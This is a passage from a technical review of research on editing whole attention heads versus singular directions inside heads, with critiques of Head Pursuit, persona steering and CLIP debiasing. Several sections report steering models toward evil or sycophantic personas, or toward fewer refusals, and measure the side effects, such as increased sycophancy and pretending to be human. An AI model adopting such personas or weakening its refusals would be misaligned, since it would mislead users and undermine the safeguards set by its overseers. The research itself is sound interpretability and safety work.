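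When features overlap, the singular directions match them only approximately. Let x₁ = (1, 0), and let the only other feature be x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with x₁ and is perpendicular to x₂. The head therefore responds to x₁ but not to x₂, whereas reading along x₁ itself would respond to both. This is better for editing the head than a perfect match, because changing σ₁ affects only the response to x₁. With more features than dimensions, though, no direction can be perpendicular to all the other features.

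The formal theorem is narrower than this summary suggests. Its target attention comes from a matrix that already has the directions u₁ and v₁, not from a strict rule of the form "attend if both features are present", and the proof shows that training recovers this matrix. The matrix is a reasonable target because it is the least-squares approximation to the strict rule, but choosing it means the theorem assumes part of what one would like it to explain.

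### What happens in a toy model

Franco and colleagues also trained a toy model that learns its features and the weights of one head at the same time. The model has to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions well enough to recover which ones are present. Without the head, the features form ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the head has to attend to one pair of features, its QK matrix ends up with one large singular value, whose directions match these features. The two features also become perpendicular to all the rest.

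The same happened with 20 pairs in a larger model with 100 features and 50 dimensions. Every relevant feature matched a singular direction, and more important pairs had larger singular values. In a smaller run, the most important pair aligned with singular directions around step 1,500 of training, and the next around step 4,000. Soon after, one of the features shifted abruptly, apparently because this reduced its overlap with another feature.

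This bears on the earlier objection that singular directions are exactly perpendicular while a head's concepts probably aren't. In the toy model, the features become perpendicular because any overlap makes them harder to recover. But the toy model has only one head. In a language model, many heads and layers use the same features, so an arrangement of features that works for one head may not work for the others.

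Features in real models are also far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 Small deviated from the isotropic case by between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. A second theorem, which allows features to be only approximately isotropic, requires this deviation to be below 0.5.

They therefore distorted the features of the toy model by similar amounts and retrained the head. The average cosine between features and their best-matching singular directions stayed above 0.75. For comparison, a random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular directions. The result therefore shows that some alignment survives, but not that it is good enough for a clean edit. The theorem's correction for overlap improved the match considerably, so the singular directions may still be good at detecting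 features that they don't closely match.

### A test in real language models

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so we can't directly check whether a head's singular directions match them. Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of such a match. If singular directions match features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then only a few singular directions should contribute much to the attention score.

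They took the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens and split the difference into one contribution cₖ per singular direction. To measure how evenly the contributions are spread, they used

(average of |cₖ|)² / (average of cₖ²).

This is 1 if all contributions are equally large and 1/n if only one of n is non-zero.

In Pythia-160M, the measure fell during training for heads involved in the indirect-object task. By the end, one to four singular directions were usually enough to account for the score difference, though some heads needed more. The count was also small for most of the heads examined in GPT-2 on 128 prompts.

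The count slightly understates how many directions matter, because it stops as soon as the largest contributions reach the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, −2 and −3, the total is 4 and the count is one, although the other three contributions are not negligible. The measure of evenness avoids this problem because it ignores the signs.

A few large singular values could produce the same pattern without any alignment. To test this, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values. The contributions were then spread much more evenly, and their spread no longer changed during training. This is good evidence that the trained directions align with the vectors the head receives.

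The comparison with rotated directions is weaker evidence that singular value decomposition is the best way to divide a head, because rotating the directions produces a different QK matrix, one that the model never learned to use. A stricter control would keep the matrix and split it in some other way. If that split gave equally few contributions, there would be no reason to prefer singular directions. Even if one or two singular directions explain why a head attends to a name, they may do other things on other text.

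### Where singular directions mix concepts

The theory covers only the QK matrix, but most attempts to edit a concept change the OV matrix, for which there is no equivalent theorem. A simple example shows that the OV matrix's singular directions can mix concepts the head handles separately.

Suppose a head reads the feature a for "French" and writes p, and it reads the feature b for "plural" and writes q. Both have strength 1. The features a and b are perpendicular, but p and q overlap slightly, with a cosine of 0.1. One might expect two singular directions that nearly match the two concepts. Instead, the directions the head reads from are

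u₁ = (a + b)/√2 and u₂ = (a − b)/√2,

with singular values of about 1.05 and 0.95. So each direction contains both concepts in equal amounts.

Now suppose the input contains "French" but not "plural". The unedited head writes p. Multiplying the whole head by 5 adds 4p, which strengthens only the "French" signal, as intended. Multiplying only the first singular value by 5 adds 2p + 2q, so it adds as much "plural" as "French", although nothing in the input was plural. In this case, editing a singular direction has a worse side effect than scaling the whole head.

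The mixing is severe because the two strengths are equal. If they were 3 and 2, the directions the head reads from would be only about 7 degrees away from a and b. If they were 9.23 and 8.87, like the singular values of the "they" and "he" directions in head 9.7, an overlap of 0.04 would rotate the directions the head reads from by about 23 degrees. The "they" and "he" directions still write recognisably different pronouns, so near-equal singular values don't always cause severe mixing. But a rotation of this size might not show up in a short list of the most strongly affected tokens.

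If two singular values are equal, the decomposition determines only the plane containing their directions. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid, and which pair we get depends on the software. Exact equality is unlikely in a trained model, but when the values are close, a small change to the weights can rotate the directions a long way. Gentile and colleagues found that CLIP's singular directions hardly changed when they fine-tuned it on pictures of flowers, pets or birds. That is encouraging, but they describe their measure as comparing subspaces, so it may miss rotations within a plane.

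A head also has a limited number of singular directions. A head of rank 64 has only 64, while the induction head in Kissane and colleagues' two-layer model had hundreds of features. Franco and colleagues tested a toy head with five singular directions on five to ten pairs of features. The pairs with the highest target scores each kept their own direction, and the rest shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head could no longer distinguish the features that shared this direction, and it sometimes matched a feature with the wrong partner. Editing the shared direction would affect all of these features.

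The weakest directions often matter. In Pythia-160M, many of the largest contributions to the score came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. In head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small, the direction with the highest mask of the three was the 28th strongest. As with the OV matrix, the size of a contribution also depends on the input.

Labelling the top three directions, as Cho and colleagues did, can therefore miss important functions. The top directions may also reflect something broader than a concept. They found that words with specific meanings, such as famous names, tend to have larger components along the top directions than vague words such as pronouns, especially on the side of the token the head attends to. So weakening such a direction might reduce how much the head takes from informative words in general, whatever concept it is labelled with.

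## Experiments that scale, invert or remove whole heads

To edit whole heads, an experimenter only needs to find heads that carry the target concept, without knowing which directions in each head carry which concept. Basile and colleagues designed Head Pursuit to rank heads for this purpose and tested it on question answering, toxic language, image classification and captioning. In several of these tests, something other than the target also changed.

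### How Head Pursuit ranks heads

Suppose we want the heads that write colour words. Basile and colleagues run the model on many inputs and record one head's output on each, averaged over the tokens of the prompt or the patches of the picture. These vectors are the rows of a matrix H. A second matrix, D, has one row for each colour word, namely the vector that the model uses to compute that word's logit. The method looks for weights W such that

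H ≈ W D

while using only a limited number of words, typically 50. It adds words one at a time and refits W after each, much as SITH chooses concepts for a singular direction, but it fits all the rows of H together and allows negative weights. The next word is always the one whose vector has the largest dot products with the rows of H − W D, adding up their absolute values.

The head's score is the share of the variance in H that W D explains. If D contains the model's whole vocabulary instead of only colour words, the chosen words serve as a label for the head. One head in the language model Mistral-7B gets "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another gets "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", which Basile and colleagues label "politics".

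Because of the absolute values and negative weights, the score ignores the direction of the effect. A head that lowers the logits of colour words scores as high as one that raises them by the same amount. Amplifying a head that lowers them should make colour words rarer, so a set of top-ranked heads may include some that counteract the intended edit. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small is an example of a head that lowers logits.

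### Countries and toxic language

Basile and colleagues looked for heads in Mistral-7B that write country names. They used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, where country names make up just over 6 per cent of the answers. After they inverted eight heads, 0.8 per cent of the total, scores on the questions with country answers fell noticeably, and scores on all the other questions fell more gradually. Kadem and Zheng overstate the result when they write that the edit preserves accuracy on other categories.

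The comparisons suggest that the method is somewhat selective. Inverting random heads had no significant effect on either group of questions. Basile and colleagues also tried a simpler ranking, based on the average logit that a head's output gives to country words. Inverting the heads selected this way hurt performance on both groups equally.

They had expected some effect on the other questions, because the two groups are not cleanly separated. The answer to "Who was the first president of Mexico?" is a person, but the model still has to use information about a country. The damage to such questions could therefore come from heads that carry only country information. Measuring the damage on questions that don't involve countries would be more informative.

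To rank the heads for toxic language, they used some of the offensive words that another language model had picked out of Mistral's own replies. A classifier then labelled the edited model's replies as toxic or not. The table gives the rate of toxic replies as a fraction of the unedited model's rate, for two sets of prompts designed to provoke them.

| Heads inverted | RealToxicityPrompts: chosen heads | RealToxicityPrompts: random heads | TET: chosen heads | TET: random heads |
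|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Offensive words that were not used to choose the heads also fell to 0.72 and 0.56 of their usual frequency when 32 heads were inverted. So the heads encode something broader than the words on the list.

But both measures concern toxicity, and Basile and colleagues report nothing about the quality of the replies. A model that had become less fluent, or had stopped answering the question, could also get a lower toxicity score. Inverting the random heads didn't reduce toxicity much, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the chosen heads may matter more for writing in general.

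### Captions

Basile and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines Mistral with an image encoder, for one-sentence captions and counted words about colours, sentiments and quantity. They also measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. They report all figures relative to the unedited model.

| Concept | 16 heads, α = −1: target words | CIDEr | 32 heads, α = 5: target words | CIDEr |
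|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.91 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

Even this crude edit gives considerable control. Inverting 16 heads removes most of the target words, and multiplying 32 heads by five increases them by at least 60 per cent, while the captions remain fairly close to human ones. But editing more heads doesn't always strengthen the effect. With α = 5, colour words rose to 1.53 times their usual number with 8 heads, 1.39 times with 16, and 2.44 times with 32. Perhaps some of the heads ranked 9th to 16th lower the logits of colour words.

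CIDEr is a poor measure of side effects. Human captions mention colours, so a caption that omits them will score lower even if nothing else has changed. A caption can also lose one detail and still score well. When Basile and colleagues amplified the colour heads, "a small dachshund" in a pink sweater became "a black and brown dog", so the caption no longer gave the dog's size or breed. Amplifying the sentiment heads turned a young woman with "long brown hair" into a happy girl with "long hair". Amplifying the quantity heads turned two women walking dogs into "three people".

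These illustrations don't show that the heads carry several concepts. A one-sentence caption has room for few details, so a model that mentions feelings more often may mention colours less often for that reason alone. Basile and colleagues had word lists for all three concepts and could have counted colour words while they edited the sentiment heads, but their tables give only the count for the target concept.

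The same experiment on Google's Gemma3-12B shows why the count of colour words should be read alongside a measure of caption quality. Inverting 32 random heads cut colour words to 0.27 of their usual number, while inverting the 32 heads chosen for colour left the number almost unchanged, at 1.06. The random heads had the larger effect only because inverting them ruined the captions, with CIDEr at 0.25, and ruined captions contain few colour words. With eight heads, inverting the chosen set cut colour words to 0.33 at a CIDEr of 0.97, while inverting the random set had almost no effect.

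### Digits and traffic signs

The clearest side effect in these experiments appeared in image classification. Basile and colleagues chose heads for each of six datasets, inverted them, and measured accuracy on all six. Inverting the heads chosen for either of two digit datasets also caused a large drop in accuracy on a dataset of German traffic signs. Basile and colleagues suggest that these heads help recognise numbers, which appear on speed-limit signs.

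That may be right, but accuracy on traffic signs is also unusually easy to disrupt. With 32 random heads inverted, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's median accuracy on traffic signs was 0.88 of normal, and its accuracy was 0.50 or lower in a quarter of the random sets. The median was 0.41 in Gemma3-12B and 0.38 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at 0.92 or above in all three models, so some of the loss of accuracy on traffic signs may have little to do with digits.

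One could test this by dividing the signs into those with and without numbers. If the digit heads help only with numbers, inverting them should hurt performance on speed-limit signs but not on stop signs. That result would not show that the heads are polysemantic, because recognising or writing numbers is a single function that is useful on both datasets.

### What the side effects prove

Such side effects have at least three possible explanations. The head may be polysemantic, so the edit changes a second concept directly. The two tasks may overlap, so changing the target concept alone can damage both. Or the edit may push activations outside their usual range, so later layers respond in ways they otherwise wouldn't. Different controls can distinguish these explanations.

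| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic head | In a single head, edit only the part of the output that carries the target concept | The target still changes, but the side effect shrinks |
| Overlapping tasks | Remove the concept in another way, such as painting over the numbers on signs | The same side effect appears |
| Unusual activations | Replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated input | The target still suffers, but the side effect disappears |

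The last control works because the replacement is an output that the head produces on an unrelated input. The replacement scrambles everything the head carries, so a side effect from polysemanticity should remain. The control isn't perfect, since an output that is ordinary for the head can still be unusual in combination with what the other heads write.

Editing heads one at a time is also important, because a side effect of editing several together doesn't show that any single head is polysemantic. Basile and colleagues inverted 8 to 32 heads at once. A set of 32 might contain thirty heads that carry only colour and two that have little to do with colour, and those two could cause the side effect.

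The random heads come from the same layers as the chosen ones, which rules out the possibility that inverting any heads in those layers would have the same effect. But inverting a head that writes short vectors changes the residual stream very little. A test for unusual activations should therefore use random heads that write vectors about as long as those of the chosen heads.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce activations that differ from a network's natural ones. The difference can be harmless or can mislead the experimenter, depending on the network.

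Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to measure how far an edit goes. They work with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a matching false one. Let a be the activation of some direction on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second, and let m be their average. If an edit sets the activation to v, its dose is

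λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the other prompt. Doses below −1 move it further than the natural difference between the prompts.

The same operation can produce very different doses. Suppose the activation is 3 on true statements and −3 on false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement gives a dose of 0, and inverting it gives a dose of −1, which is an ordinary value. But if the activation is 8 on true statements and 6 on false ones, setting it to zero on a true statement gives a dose of −7, and inverting it gives a dose of −15. Nobody has reported such doses for the heads that Basile and colleagues inverted, so we can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

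### When later layers compensate

An edit can also have fewer side effects than the head's output would suggest, because later layers compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) demonstrated this compensation for whole attention layers during factual recall. Ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss, and affected only a few later layers. The compensation also appeared in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a model to cope with missing parts.

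It is natural to imagine spare components that switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the compensating components are active all along. In the normal model they push against the component that the experimenter removes, and once it is gone there is less to push against. Let E be how much a later component supports the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, they find that

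E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are fixed numbers for each component. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, so it opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, and at −1 it contributes +4. An experimenter who compared only the normal and the edited model would see a component that seems to have come to the rescue.

They tested this in four language models that had to judge statements as true or false. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects at other doses well, which favours a proportional response over a switch, at least for small edits. Most of the evidence concerns single neurons, selected because they write words related to truth. But in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed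 the same rule, all with a negative γ.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation checked. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation restores 30 per cent of a whole head's direct effect across layers, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Compensation can hide a side effect. Suppose the head from the earlier example, which writes 3 along colour and 2 along location, is followed by a head that always writes −0.5 times the first head's location signal. The total for location is then 2 − 1 = 1. If we invert the first head, the total becomes −2 + 1 = −1, so location changes by 2 instead of 4. Colour still changes by 6, so the edit looks twice as selective as it would without the later head.

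Later heads may offset a smaller share of larger edits. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that the response levels off at doses beyond −1. If the later head in the example can't write more than 1.5 in either direction, multiplying the first head's output by 5 raises the total for location from 1 to 8.5. A proportional response would have kept the total to 5.

If later layers cancel a side effect, behaviour stays the same on the tested inputs, but the side effect may still appear on others, because Rushing and Nanda found that which neurons compensate varies from prompt to prompt. Experimenters can check for a cancelled side effect by holding the outputs of all later layers at their normal values while they edit the head. If performance on the second task drops only under this condition, the head contributes to that task and something later is compensating.

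### How a head's role depends on other heads

Compensation is one way the effect of removing a head depends on the rest of the model. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence more generally in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to make the model better at one task, keeping its weights fixed.

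A gate could end up near 1 because its head is useful or because it makes no difference. Training was therefore continued twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0. If the gate stays high both times, the head facilitates the task. If it stays low both times, the head interferes with the task. If the gate follows the push, the head is irrelevant.

They repeated this ten times for each model and task with different random seeds. The results varied widely. The ranges in the table are across the four models.

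| Task | Heads that facilitate in all ten runs | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads with little overlap, each set able to do the task, and that many heads have no fixed role. We would expect some of this variation between runs from redundancy. If two heads do the same work, one run may keep the first and another the second, though neither head has changed what it computes.

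Some of it may also be noise, because the share in the last column grows with the number of runs. For syntax, about 26 per cent of heads facilitated the task in a typical run. If these heads had been chosen at random in each run, about 95 per cent of heads would have facilitated the task at least once. Around 70 per cent actually did, so the runs overlap more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

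In each model, more than half of the heads interfered with syntax in at least one run and more than two thirds facilitated it in at least one, so at least 19 per cent must have done both. Redundancy doesn't easily explain this, but the two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams shows how it could happen. Head B is useful when it cancels head A's false predictions. If a gate removes head A, head B still writes the negative of predictions that head A no longer makes, and the model does better without head B.

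Side effects measured one head at a time may not predict the side effects of editing sixteen heads at once, so the sixteen need to be tested together.

Nam and colleagues also tried to remove one ability while keeping a closely related one. They used two kinds of prompt for each of six simple tasks, such as giving a word's plural or antonym. One kind contained ten examples, and the other contained an instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five of the tasks to make the model fail with one kind of prompt and succeed with the other, then tested the gated model on the sixth.

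On the sixth task, gates that targeted learning from examples eliminated that ability, reducing accuracy to zero. The side effects on the other ability ranged from small to severe. For plurals, gates that removed instruction following lowered accuracy with examples only from 98 to 92 per cent. Gates that removed learning from examples lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 per cent. Instruction following was well preserved in three of the six tasks, and learning from examples in four.

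This is good evidence that whole heads can sometimes separate two abilities. It probably helped that the training explicitly rewarded keeping the other ability, whereas Head Pursuit ranks heads by the target concept alone. The gates also can't invert or amplify a head, so they avoid producing some of the more unusual activations. But the method protects only the abilities that the experimenter includes in the training.

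### Three heads for six personas

Work on personas makes a stronger case for heads as units of control. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The usual way to induce a persona is to subtract the model's average activations when told not to adopt it from the average when told to adopt it, then add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. Large multiples make the text incoherent.

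Izawa and colleagues found that the direction of this difference changes sharply at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the persona direction and the whole layer's contribution. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. They call these style modulation heads.

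They then compared adding the persona vector at these three heads with adding it elsewhere. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for persona strength and for coherence. Because stronger edits usually make replies less coherent, they varied the strength and calculated the average persona score achievable at a coherence of 80 or more. For the humorous persona in Qwen, this score was 60.7 when the vector was added at the three heads, 28.9 at the output of the whole attention layer, and 17.8 at the residual stream after the layer of neurons.

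Across all the personas, whether induced or suppressed, steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Steering the residual stream just after attention worked better for making Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

However, this experiment adds a direction to the heads' output and leaves the rest unchanged, rather than scaling whole heads. The three heads are the same for every persona, so the direction must determine whether the model shows humour or evil. Multiplying the heads' whole output by 5 would presumably strengthen whatever persona was present. The result supports the idea that heads are a good place to edit, but gives little evidence that the whole head is the smallest useful unit.

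In their one experiment on whole heads, Izawa and colleagues told Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed stable. Removing the heads in layer 20 didn't make Qwen worse at following instructions. Removing random heads didn't weaken the persona. The high-scoring heads therefore seem to have little to do with facts or instructions, and if "style" counts as one function, they may be close to monosemantic.

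The strength of this evidence depends on the tests for side effects. In the same study, MMLU scores changed by at most half a per cent for five of the six personas, even when steering had made the text incoherent, so a standard benchmark can fail to detect obvious damage. Coherence is a better check, but it wouldn't show, for example, that a model without these heads had become worse at imitating a poet.

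The pattern of three heads in one layer may also be specific to these models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and the larger Qwen3-30B.

### Side effects when nobody edits a head

If side effects came mainly from polysemantic heads, we might expect methods that don't edit heads to avoid them. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods with a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl. Each method finds a direction for some behaviour, then adds it to the model's activations or removes it from them. Four do this in the residual stream. The fifth also removes the direction from the outputs of whole attention layers and layers of neurons, but none of the five selects individual heads.

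Siu and colleagues steered three small models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured what happened to other behaviours. They summarise these changes in a figure they call entanglement,

√(average of (score after steering − score before)²),

where the average is over all the datasets outside the target. If one score rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.2 and a third stays the same, entanglement is about 0.13. The squares remove the signs, so an improvement counts as much as a loss.

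All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and pretending to be human, got worse by up to 76 per cent. Making a model refuse less often lowered its scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted political views up to 25 per cent to the right in some cases and up to 28 per cent to the left in others.

A side effect on its own is weak evidence that a head is polysemantic, because editing a single direction in the residual stream has similar side effects. The behaviour targeted by the edit and the one changed by accident may share that direction, or the model may use one process for both. For instance, refusing a harmful request and judging an action to be wrong could easily share a step.

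The benchmark also shows that the side effects a study finds depend on which tests it uses. In the 2025 version, steering a model to produce harmful text changed social behaviours more than it changed reasoning or performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Earlier studies usually checked only the latter two, where the effects were relatively small. Basile and colleagues checked even less in their captioning experiments, where CIDEr was their only measure of anything besides the target. Running tests as broad as the benchmark's on edits to whole heads, and on equally strong edits to the residual stream, would show whether editing heads has more side effects.

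## Experiments that edit directions inside a head

If smaller units give more precise control, editing a few directions inside a head should change the target as much as editing the whole head, with fewer side effects. The most direct comparison so far uses CLIP and Waterbirds, a bird dataset.

### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Waterbirds combines photographs of land birds and waterbirds with backgrounds of land or water. A model that relies on the background will often misclassify a waterbird in front of a forest. Researchers therefore report overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.

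Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, tried to reduce this reliance by removing the heads that deal with location. To find these heads, they developed a labelling method called TextSpan. CLIP's final vector for a picture is a sum of contributions, and most of the direct contributions that matter come from the heads in the last four layers. For each of these heads, TextSpan works as follows:

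1. Record what the head contributes to the final vector on many pictures.
2. Take the dot product of each contribution with each of 3,498 short descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. Choose the description whose dot product varies most from picture to picture.
3. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough descriptions, for example 60.

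These descriptions capture most of what CLIP needs for classification. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions can express and replaced everything else with averages, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent.

Some heads are easy to label. The top five descriptions for head 8 in layer 22 are all of photos with letters (V, F, D, T and X), and those for head 11 in layer 21 are all of places, such as the Arizona desert and Seoul. Head 0 in layer 20 is harder to label. Its descriptions include Hungary, New England and the English countryside, but also "Futuristic technological concept" and "Playful siblings". Removing this head to get rid of location information might also remove information about these unrelated concepts.

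Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the location heads by hand, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L, the version of CLIP they studied most closely, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. It rose less in a smaller version (45.6 to 57.5) and a larger one (37.2 to 43.3).

### Removing directions instead of heads

Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment in ViT-L with singular directions. Their method, SITH, describes what each direction writes as a combination of concepts. The last four layers have 64 heads in total, each with 64 directions. That makes 4,096 directions, too many to read by hand, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate from 1 to 5 how closely each direction's concepts relate to backgrounds or locations. They then set a direction's singular value to zero if its rating was 3 or higher.

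| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Location directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing directions gave the largest gains, 9.2 points overall and 22.7 points in the worst group. But removing whole heads gave 8.3 and 20.1 points, about 90 per cent of those gains.

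It is also doubtful that the remaining advantage comes from using smaller units. The figure of 68.0 comes from Gentile and colleagues, who repeated Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment with the heads' outputs set to zero so that both methods would use zero ablation. That is reasonable, but the original experiment replaced the outputs with averages and reached 72.9, which is higher than the result for directions. Replacing directions with averages might improve their result too. The kind of ablation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size of the unit.

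The two experiments with heads may also differ in how they affect later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues removed only the heads' direct contributions to the final vector, so later heads still received the location information. Setting a singular value to zero changes the head's weights and therefore the input to every later layer.

Worst-group accuracy can also change a lot by chance. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads from ViT-L, the best of five attempts raised it by 10 points, to 57.7. The average was presumably lower, but if a lucky choice of random heads can add 10 points, a difference of 2.6 points between two deliberate choices isn't strong evidence that one unit is better.

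If the advantage is real, removing directions might work better because it spares useful information in the location heads, which is what "cleaner control" means. Or it might work better because it also removes location information from heads that TextSpan's users hadn't marked, which would make the edit more thorough but not cleaner. Removing location directions only from the marked heads could show which explanation is right. If worst-group accuracy still exceeded 68.0, sparing the other directions in those heads would be a good explanation. Otherwise, the advantage probably came from the unmarked heads.

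### Why the difference may be small in CLIP

Removing a location head and removing only its location directions should give similar results if most of the head's directions are about location. Many late heads in CLIP seem to have a theme. Gentile and colleagues list the five strongest directions of several heads. In head 2 of layer 22, these are about outdoor locations, event rooms, shops, roads and places connected with travel. Removing all five is not very different from removing the head. In other heads, the strongest directions also share a single theme, such as materials, letters or people.

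So CLIP may be an easy case for editing whole heads. A harder case would be a head like the one in Llama 3.2-1B whose attention responds to both holidays and places. Removing such a head entirely should do noticeably more harm than removing one of its directions.

Even in CLIP, some single directions combine more than one concept. In the head for materials, the description of one direction includes "comforting drink", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", and Gentile and colleagues label it "steel + drink". A direction in another head combines shirts with tables. Setting the singular value of either direction to zero would remove both of its concepts. These examples come from only a few heads, so they don't show how common such mixtures are.

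The labels also describe only one side of a direction. SITH describes the strongest direction of head 4 in layer 23 as reading women and writing men. In head 8 of the same layer, one direction reads orange and writes purple, and another reads yellow and writes blue. Someone who removes a direction because it writes "blue" also changes how the head responds to yellow things. A label such as "blue" therefore doesn't fully describe when the edit will matter, though this need not be a problem, since the written direction determines what reaches later layers.

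### Removing the background altogether

Waterbirds measures whether an edit makes CLIP better at classifying birds. It doesn't measure whether the edit damages the model's ability to count objects, read letters, or recognise colours or beaches.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) examines this last problem by having the model classify the background instead of the bird. The paper distinguishes parts of the model that represent the background from parts that associate the background with a kind of bird. TextSpan's descriptions don't clearly separate the two, and most of the marked heads seem to represent the background. Removing them would therefore erase the model's information about backgrounds, when the aim was only to stop it from using backgrounds to identify birds.

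Whether that counts as a side effect depends on what the model is for. Someone who only wants to sort birds doesn't need it to recognise beaches, but someone who uses the same model to search holiday photos does. Using singular directions doesn't solve the problem, because SITH also looks for directions that represent backgrounds in general. If the model uses one "beach" direction for every task, removing it affects all of them. To keep the model's ability to recognise beaches, we would have to edit whatever connects beaches to waterbirds, which may be in a different head or outside the heads.

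### An edit that barely changes its target

Gentile and colleagues also tried to make CLIP less responsive to unsafe content, such as violence and nudity. They used ViSU, a dataset in which each safe picture and caption has an unsafe counterpart. Given a caption, the model has to find the matching picture in a collection of safe and unsafe ones, or given a picture, the matching caption. It should return the safe version even when the query is unsafe.

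GPT-5-mini rated each direction against seven categories of unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues set the singular value to 0 if the rating was 4 or 5, and to −1 if it was 3. They describe the second change as inverting the direction, but it also replaces the direction's original strength with a fixed one. A direction with a singular value of 5 becomes much weaker, while one with a singular value of 0.5 becomes twice as strong. Oddly, the rule also changes moderately unsafe directions more than strongly unsafe ones with the same singular value σ, by σ + 1 rather than σ.

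The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right safe item was among the first ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers retrained for safety.

| Model | Safe caption | Safe picture | Unsafe caption | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 75.1 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| Unsafe directions edited | 74.5 | 77.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

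Gentile and colleagues write that the edit improves retrieval, particularly for unsafe queries. The improvements are 0.2 and 1.5 points. Safe-CLIP, which was retrained, scores 17.0 and 23.4 points higher than unedited CLIP on the same queries, but it started from a different version of CLIP, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

They also point out that their edited model does better than Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so does the unedited model. The edit has little effect on either safe or unsafe queries. Any sufficiently weak edit would do as little harm on safe queries, so we can conclude almost nothing from this result about whether singular directions separate safe from unsafe content.

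The effect may be weak because unsafe content is spread thinly over many directions that each got a low rating, or because it is outside the attention heads of the last four layers. The descriptions may also be too inaccurate for GPT-5-mini to find the right directions. The retrieval scores can't show which of these explanations apply.

### Strengthening useful directions

In their other editing experiment, Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions that seemed useful for a classification task and weakened the rest. They first broke each class name down into related concepts, leaving out the class names themselves. They then gave each direction a relevance score

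R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

Here wₖ is the weight of concept k in the direction's description, and sₖ is its similarity to the closest concept from the task. They multiplied the singular value by

α = max(0.8, R + τ),

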